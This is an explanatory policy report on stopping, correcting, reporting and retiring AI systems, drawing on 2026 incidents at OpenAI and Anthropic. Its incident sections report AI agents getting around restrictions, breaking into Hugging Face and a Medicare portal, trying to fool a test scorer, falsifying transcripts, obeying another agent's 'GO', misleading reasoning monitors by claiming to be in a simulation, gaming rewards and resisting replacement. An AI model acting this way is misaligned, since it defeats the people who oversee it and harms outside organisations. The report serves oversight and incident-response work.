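Even a three-minute delay may be too long for actions that B cannot undo. B can require approval before each rejection, or limit each agent to 20 rejections an hour, which works even when no one is monitoring the agents.

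### Internal use: OpenAI's long-running model

The best evidence on stopping agents comes from 2026, and most of it concerns internal use and testing, not systems released to the public. Stopping an agent should be easier in these settings, because the developer usually controls the servers and has no customers who depend on the system.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some staff access to it. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack. Earlier models had given up when restrictions blocked them, but this one spent an hour getting past them and posted its results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

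After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. Checks on single actions had not been enough, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. This is quick, but the user who decides whether to continue also wants the task finished.

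OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure, and has been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often.

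The pause could not undo what the model had already published. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. After stopping an agent, a developer still has to find out what it sent, changed or published.

### Testing: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured skill at cyberattacks, so OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

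METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the cyber test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took it offline and revoked their access. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board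 or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. In the clearest case, the June alert, staff had seen a problem and could presumably have stopped the test, but no rule required them to stop it when they could not be sure it was safe.

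Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR could not establish why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence linking the breach to its own agents on 20 July.

By then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal research systems. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. One agent working at the pace of B's agent would have taken about 10,000 actions in that time.

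OpenAI also failed to stop every copy at first. By 23 July, it had reports that all work with that family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still handling a little traffic.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different records, but either way a developer should keep a log that the agent cannot reach.

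METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's response and planned remedies were outside their scope, so the response times above come from the company's own account. That account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they are still unsure, they must pause it, whereas in June the test continued. OpenAI is also building tools to stop a type of agent or test across the whole company.

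OpenAI's target allows another 30 minutes for notifying staff, so a pause could still come an hour after a monitor flags the activity. In B's example, one agent takes 1,800 actions in that time. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI aims in the long term to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, and the June alert shows that staff can receive a warning and still let the activity continue.

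The attack is poor evidence of how often a released model would behave this way, because OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test. In the company's later experiments, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The slow response and the overlooked copy are more relevant to released products because they were failures of the organisation.

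### Testing: Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own cyber tests. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to others. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment left the connection open.

The main failure here was in detection. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar objects that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a check every few hours could have caught them while they were under way.

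Two of the incidents concern whether an agent will stop by itself. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In the other, a research model halted its attack once it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the session, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck.

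A developer should give every agent a way to report that a task is impossible and stop working on it. This might have helped in a test at OpenAI, where no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. But the developer should not rely on agents to use this option.

Anthropic's main remedy is a classifier that flags attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes nearly all the delay for behaviour the classifier recognises. Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the models continuously and end any run that exceeds its permitted scope.

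### Pausing development

Nolan (2026) reports that both companies also paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, and the company paused training again in September. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own cyber tests, and suspended its riskier training environments. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them.

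In February, Anthropic corrected Claude Mythos Preview during training by discarding three days' work, because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use.

The pauses are good evidence that both companies will interrupt expensive work, but weaker evidence that they would stop a released model, because no customer lost a service. The closest example from a public release is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, but that was a response to a government restriction, not to an agent already doing harm.

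### When a model's reasoning is hard to monitor

Several of these remedies rely on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. But it has reported that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. In general, a monitor has less evidence when a model writes down less of its reasoning or leaves out what led to an action.

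A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning, and they caught the other incidents but missed this one because they accepted the model's claim. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents.

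A second monitor, like a second filter for misuse, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous actions will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but may still miss close to 20% if the same false claim gets past both.

Control should therefore rest on measures that use different evidence. B could combine a monitor of the agent's reasoning with a check on each action and a network log that the agent cannot edit. B should also give the agent as little access as possible, to limit the harm even if every monitor fails. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after the July attack and now wants several independent controls for each security objective. Anthropic's results come from incidents it already knew about, so its monitors may do worse on new kinds of failure.

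### The costs of stopping

Stopping a system after its public release can harm people who depend on it. If B halts its agent on a Monday morning, forty employers may have applicants arriving for interviews that no recruiter knows about. B could send each employer a daily list of bookings so that staff can carry on by phone. A hospital needs a similar plan for watching patients while its sepsis alerts are off, and its nurses need to practise it. Developers should limit these harms by making stops narrower and fallbacks better, rather than by leaving a dangerous system running.

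People can also misuse a stop function. An attacker who stole B's credentials could shut down hiring at every customer. An applicant could hide text in a CV to trigger the circuit breaker just before a rival's interview. A government could press a developer to cut off a service for political reasons. A stop command becomes more attractive to anyone seeking disruption as the number of copies it reaches grows.

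Agents may also obey commands from the wrong source. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. B's agents should accept commands to stop or resume only through a channel that verifies the sender and that other agents cannot use.

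B can put stronger safeguards on stops that affect more customers. Any engineer on duty could pause one employer's agents, while a stop for all customers would need two people. If the second person did not answer within five minutes, the first could go ahead alone. B should record every pause or stop and review it afterwards.

Restarting usually calls for more caution than stopping, because pausing B's agent unnecessarily loses some hours of work, while restarting it before the fault is fixed brings the fault back. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July without understanding how the agents had been communicating. Before B restarts its agent, somebody other than the engineer who wrote the repair should confirm what caused the fault, test that the repair works, and check that no old copy is still running.

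## Correcting failures and reporting them

Stopping a faulty system prevents further harm, but it leaves the fault in place and the earlier harm unrepaired. Suppose Company B's hiring agent had wrongly rejected 400 applicants by the time B stopped it. B can deal with the failure in nine steps, some of which overlap:

1. Detect the failure. An employer phones at 9:10 because an applicant who had accepted an interview has received a rejection. B notes the time, since a legal deadline may run from it.
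2. Contain it. B revokes the agent's access to email and calendars for all forty employers.
3. Preserve the evidence. B copies the logs, emails, instructions, model version and tool settings to a place the agent cannot reach.
4. Judge the severity. B counts the people affected and checks whether the harm is continuing, whether B can undo it, and whether it falls mainly on one group.
5. Notify. B tells the employers that morning, and the authorities if the law requires it.
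6. Find the cause. The calendar tool had changed its date format, so the agent read an interview on 3 November as 11 March and concluded that the applicant had missed it.
7. Correct the fault and its effects. B repairs the date handling and restores the 400 interviews.
8. Confirm that the correction works. Someone who did not write the repair replays that night's cases.
9. Look for the same fault elsewhere. B searches earlier weeks, and its other products that use the calendar tool.

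B must preserve the evidence before repairing anything, because fixing the date handling first may erase the only copy of the faulty settings. B should also notify the employers before it knows why the agent failed, since they don't need that information to phone applicants.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out a similar procedure, in which response teams establish an incident's root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI "may" then hold a retrospective "if needed", which is a weak commitment to the step most likely to prevent a repeat. The framework describes reporting to authorities last, using information from the investigation and repair. OpenAI commits to meeting the legal deadlines, but staff who followed that order literally could spend the whole reporting period investigating.

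### Turning a cause into a permanent test

Engineers in other industries keep a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which links each failure to its cause and repair. Pan and colleagues apply the method to AI and look for causes at four levels, since one incident may have causes at all of them. In B's case, the calendar tool returned dates in an unexpected format (a component failure). The agent did not check whether the dates made sense (a failure in how it carried out the task). It rejected people whom B had told it to refer to a recruiter (a failure of conduct), and nobody at B was tracking changes to the tool (a failure of governance). If B fixed only the date format, the next unexpected change could cause the same harm.

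Each cause should produce a test that later versions must pass. OpenAI has published an account of incidents in cyber tests that outside organisations ran on its models. One of these organisations, Irregular, had meant to isolate its tests from the internet, but a misconfiguration let the models reach it. A testing company could turn that finding into a permanent check as follows:

- It writes down the assumption that failed, which is that nothing inside the test environment can reach the internet.
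- It writes a small program that tries to contact an outside server from inside the environment by several routes. If any attempt succeeds, the evaluation cannot start.
- It recreates the old misconfiguration in a safe copy and confirms that the program detects it. Otherwise the check might have missed the original fault too.
- It runs the program before every evaluation and after every change to the environment, and keeps a link to the incident so that nobody later deletes the check as pointless.

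This check would not have helped in another incident in the same account, where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could find their own tools. A suitable check there would test whether the environment blocks contact with machines outside the agreed targets.

A model's behavior varies between runs, so testers need to repeat their tests. If a model misuses an open connection in one run out of ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. Testers need 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

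### When a provider must correct or withdraw a system

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system keeps further copies off the market. Recalling it means getting it back from deployers or taking it out of service there. Disabling it would usually be enough if it runs on the provider's own servers.

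The words "reason to consider" prevent B from avoiding the duty by declining to draw a conclusion. A monthly sample showing 74% accuracy against the declared 85% would give B such a reason.

B must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, importers and its authorised representative in the EU. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, B must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem. It must also tell the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices such products) and any outside body that certified the system about the non-compliance and the corrective action. Article 20 does not require B to tell the applicants, so B should agree with each employer on who will contact them.

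For hiring products, Article 20 applies from 2 December 2027.

### Reporting deadlines

Article 20 depends on whether a system complies, while the reporting duty in Article 73 depends on harm. A "serious incident" under the Act is one in which a system's failure directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
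- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If B's agent rejected 400 people at random, that would probably not be a serious incident. If it rejected mostly women, B might have broken discrimination law and would have to report it.

The table sets these deadlines beside those in the European Commission's text of the Code of Practice and the two American state laws.

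| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code of Practice, Commitment 9** | Signatory, to the AI Office and any relevant national authority | Awareness that its model was involved | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| **Code, later reports** | The same | The initial report; then resolution of the incident | Updates at least every four weeks while unresolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
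| **AI Act, Article 73** | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Awareness of the incident by the provider or, where applicable, the deployer | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise |
| **California, SB 53** | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
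| **New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027)** | Large developer, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer's knowledge of the incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines are outer limits. Article 73 requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Legislators amended both the AI Act and the RAISE Act in 2026, so anyone required to report should check the current wording, especially on what starts New York's 72-hour deadline.

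The Code's deadlines also apply when a signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. If a signatory learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, its initial report is due by 6 March, except in exceptional circumstances. The report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the signatory's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. If the signatory files on 6 March, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July and must include a root cause analysis. A signatory that does not yet have all the information records what is missing, so an unfinished investigation does not justify a late report.

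An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years. According to the Code, information about an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident, so signatories need to collect it beforehand.

Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. B can therefore cut off the agent's access at once, but should keep an untouched copy of the agent before repairing it. Article 73 and the monitoring duty in Article 72 already formally apply, although the EU has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems.

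Because Article 73 mentions the deployer, B's 15 days could, on one reading, start when Employer C notices the incident, even if C does not tell B until day 12. Article 26 requires C to inform B immediately, and B should give C a staffed phone number for this purpose.

### The Medicare portal case

An incident in Australia shows how long notification can take when no rule sets a deadline. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending when it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

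An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare web portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), just after failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent met blocks and found a way around them. The agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and the government considered the impact low.

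OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. Its email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until 19 September.

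On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him admitting that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Sending it counts in the company's favour, but the delay mattered because Services Australia could not close a weakness it did not know about.

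OpenAI now intends to notify affected organisations even when it does not fully understand what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that real-time monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. A developer also needs to make sure somebody receives the warning. It should phone a named person in the affected organisation's security team, send the technical evidence separately, and try someone else if nobody confirms receipt within an hour or two.

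On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to be reported by set deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

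### A clock that starts at awareness

Suppose a country requires developers to notify the victim of a breach within five days of becoming aware of it. A developer with good monitoring notices a breach after two days and has until day 7 to give notice. Another developer, which checks its logs only occasionally, notices a similar breach after 54 days and has until day 59. Both can comply, although the second can leave its victim uninformed for more than seven weeks longer. A developer that never checks its logs may never become aware of a breach, in which case the five days never begin.

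Such a rule would still have helped in the Medicare case. Counting from 12 August, notice would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI sent its email. But the rule would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, which made up nearly two-thirds of the total delay.

Counting the deadline from the breach itself would press developers to detect incidents quickly, but it could also discourage them from looking for old ones. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching past runs. If the deadline had expired in June, finding the breach would have shown that OpenAI had already missed the deadline, and a less scrupulous company might have decided not to search.

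A better rule would start the reporting clock when a developer becomes aware of an incident and impose a separate duty to detect incidents. The Code does part of this. Signatories must look for signs of serious incidents in sources such as police reports, news, social media and research papers, and tell users and other companies how to report them directly. However, the Code sets no deadline for detecting an incident. Signatories must report when the incident started and ended, but not when they became aware of it. Regulators should ask for that date too, because without it they cannot tell slow detection from slow reporting.

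### Near misses

The Code defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, B's agent might draft 400 wrong rejections that a recruiter happens to notice before they go out. The fault is the same as in the incident above, and a recruiter may not notice the errors next time.

Developers can learn from near misses, which are usually more common than serious incidents. If one fault in 50 leads to serious harm, a developer that studies only serious cases must wait, on average, for 50 faults before it has one to study. Sharing near misses also lets other developers check for the same weakness. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the company did not connect the warnings in time.

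Developers understandably worry that a report may give a claimant or prosecutor evidence against a company that has harmed nobody, and that the number of reports could overwhelm both them and the regulator. OpenAI's search for past misalignment, which Information Age reports has led the company to inform more than 100 organisations of incidents, gives an idea of the scale. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. If every action that a monitor blocked counted as a near miss, a regulator might receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one.

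Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office must keep the information they submit confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. This gives some reassurance but no immunity, and the statement about wrongdoing does not mention near misses. Australia may go further, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report on time. That protection should cover the reporting but not the underlying conduct, or a company could excuse any failure by reporting it promptly.

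The Code does not require a separate report for each near miss, which limits the number of reports. A report on a serious incident must include any patterns from monitoring that seem connected to it, which may be given as total numbers of near misses. Signatories may also combine similar serious incidents in one report. However, the AI Office may receive the near-miss figures only after the accident they could have helped to prevent. Near misses can still give a signatory grounds to reassess its safety framework early.

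The gap is relevant to OpenAI's handling of what it called the "wiki incident", which it discussed publicly only after a Reuters story. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as believing that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed the Code, which sets deadlines. The objection is right for serious incidents, but the Code gives no deadline for misbehaviour that causes no serious harm.

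California's law covers some of these cases. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a critical safety incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident even if nobody has been hurt.

A workable rule would have developers report a near miss within days if only luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented harm. They could send the regulator quarterly totals of other near misses by type, along with how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues want accounts of AI incidents to include such exposure figures. The regulator should not penalise a developer merely because its totals rise, since better monitoring will also find more near misses.

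## Ending support and retiring a system

Developers eventually stop repairing a system, and often withdraw it altogether. The laws and codes described so far mostly let the developer choose when. The AI Act requires Company B to monitor its hiring product throughout the product's lifetime, but does not set a minimum lifetime. The promises described above from company safety frameworks do not guarantee a minimum number of years either. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, cover a model only while it is publicly available, so the company can end that duty by withdrawing the model.

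Ending support leaves a system running without further repairs, while retiring it means switching it off. Retirement disrupts customers but stops a hosted system from doing more harm. An unsupported system that keeps running is usually the greater danger, and two EU laws deal with that danger.

### Liability for missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive. Member states had to put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, so a claimant relies on the national version.

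A maker can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and was within the maker's control. Under Article 4(5), a maker has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. A maker that can still supply a repair therefore probably remains liable after it announces the end of support, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract.

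Suppose a company sells an app in February 2027 that uses a built-in AI model to remind people to take their medicine, and ends support two years later. In 2031 a fault that the company could have repaired makes the app double a user's dose, and she falls ill. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally expires in February 2037, ten years after the product reached the market. The directive therefore gives the company a strong reason to keep repairing the app for ten years or to switch it off, though it sets no support period.

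The directive requires products to be safe but doesn't require developers to improve them, since a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. It also covers only certain harms to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. An applicant who misses an interview because B's ranking got worse would usually have no claim.

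DataGuidance's *EU* notes that Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The recital also covers software that people use through the cloud, so a hosted chatbot can count as a product. The directive's articles do not mention AI models separately, but a model built into a product would most likely count as a component. If a defect in Company A's model caused Company B's product to injure someone, that person could then claim against both companies.

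### A minimum support period

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets a minimum support period for "products with digital elements", roughly hardware and software that connect to a device or network. According to Cyberday's *Article 13.8*, the maker must support such a product for at least five years, or for its expected time in use if that is shorter. The reference page *Support period* explains that the maker must handle security vulnerabilities effectively throughout this time and show buyers the end date. The regulation is in force, but as adopted its main duties apply only from 11 December 2027.

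The regulation covers AI software that a company sells for customers to install, and any remote service that the product needs to work and the maker is responsible for. It mostly does not cover services that people use only through a website. If B sold a program for recruiters to install, it would have to support the program and its own servers behind it. If B offered the same rankings through a browser, it would probably have no such duty, and neither would A for its hosted model. The support period concerns security, so it would not oblige B to correct a slow loss of accuracy.

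Anthropic lists most of its new models as available for at least one year. If each lasted only a year, B would have to replace the hosted model in its program four times during a five-year support period.

### The steps of a retirement

Before developer A retires a model that company B uses in its product, A has to find out who depends on the model. A can see from its logs which customers send requests to the model, but it should check at least a year of logs, because a seasonal product, such as one for hiring Christmas staff, may have been idle for months. A can't see who B's customers are, so it has to ask B to warn them.

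Next, A gives notice by email and in its documentation. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check automatically, which helps when the person who received the email has left. A few weeks before the shutdown, A could switch the model off for ten minutes at a time announced in advance. Forgotten programs that still use the model would then fail while A could still turn it back on.

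A developer should offer a replacement and publish its known regressions. Developers usually name a replacement but leave most of the testing to customers. For example, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* recommends Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Opus 4.5. The newer model returns an error if a program sets the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, to anything other than the default. A customer that only changed the model's name could find its product broken.

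Until the last day an old model is available, the developer has to keep repairing security faults and maintaining safeguards, since attackers can use the model as long as anyone can. Anthropic has a category of "legacy" models that are still available but no longer receive updates. A developer that uses such a category should make clear that safeguards and security repairs continue.

On the retirement date, the developer revokes access to the model. Requests to Anthropic's retired models, for example, fail. For a company that uses the model in a hiring product, a failed request is better than an automatic switch to a model the company has not tested. A company that is retiring its own agent must also cancel the agent's keys to email and calendars and look for copies of the agent on old servers.

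A developer should keep its records for at least as long as people can sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it. The records should include the model version, instructions, test results and incident reports, but the developer should not keep users' personal data longer than necessary.

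Finally, the developer decides what happens to the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, found this better than anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Keeping the weights lets a developer rerun an old model to investigate a complaint, but the developer must also keep protecting them from theft.

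Anthropic treats retiring a model partly as a safety matter. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to harmful behaviour when it faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company also thinks models may have interests of their own, and it interviews them before retiring them.

The UK's voluntary code on the cyber security of AI includes a principle on the end of a system's life. According to the *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025), the principle covers both decommissioning a system and transferring ownership of a model or its training data. A sale needs the same care as a shutdown because the buyer may receive the weights without the customer list or the staff who know the model's faults.

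### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises the longest notice of the three large developers compared here, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, but some cloud companies that sell access to Claude set their own dates. Google promises "advance notice" in *Gemini deprecations*, last updated in June 2026, but sets no minimum. Google Cloud blocks new access one month before a model retires, but this does not amount to a month's notice for existing customers.

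| Developer | Minimum notice for standard models | Other models | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants and image models; previews may get only 2 weeks | 6 months for GPT-5; 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| **Anthropic** | 60 days | Same for all publicly released models | 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026 |
| **Google** | None stated | None stated | Earliest possible dates published for some models, sometimes extended later |

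OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027. Three months appears to be half the notice its policy promises, and OpenAI gives no reason on its deprecations page. A user on its community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Customers who trained their own versions of GPT-4.1 will lose those too. OpenAI's self-serve training closes to its remaining customers on 6 January, eight days before the shutdown, so they cannot wait until then to train a replacement.

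Google can shut down preview models much faster. On 11 November 2025, it announced that two video models would shut down the next day and two image models three days later. It has also postponed a retirement at short notice. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, in September 2026 it gave one image model more than five extra months, 18 days before the model was due to retire. The extension helped customers who were late in moving to another model, but not those who had hurried to meet the original date.

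B can use its own update plan to work out how much notice of a model's retirement it needs. It tests the new model for two weeks, then gives employers 30 days' notice and runs both versions side by side for those 30 days. It moves 5% of employers to the new version on day 44, 25% on day 58 and everyone on day 72. With 60 days' notice, B would lose the old model while three-quarters of employers still relied on it. B also wants the old model available for another 90 days in case it has to roll back, so it needs 162 days in all, which six months' notice would cover but three months' would not.

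### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from consumer ChatGPT accounts. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no deprecation period and that old GPT-4o chats now opened in GPT-5. After protests, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

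OpenAI gave that notice on 29 January 2026, 15 days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.

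Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people a day. The percentage probably understates how much paying users valued the model, because the total seems to include free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. It also doesn't measure how hard the change was for each person. Some users told Fortune's reporters or wrote online that GPT-5.2 was no substitute, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give notice.

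There were good reasons to retire the model. Anthropic estimates that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and every extra model needs monitoring and repairs. One version of GPT-4o had also flattered users dangerously. VentureBeat relays a view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of this problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But people can object to losing a useful tool without being unhealthily attached to it, and those who are attached may suffer most if it is withdrawn suddenly.

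OpenAI was entitled to retire GPT-4o, but 15 days' notice was too short. Its announcement did not give safety as a reason, and it kept offering the model through its API, so it is hard to see why consumers had to stop using it so quickly. OpenAI could have given them the three months it later gave developers, along with advice on moving their work and support for people who relied on the model emotionally.

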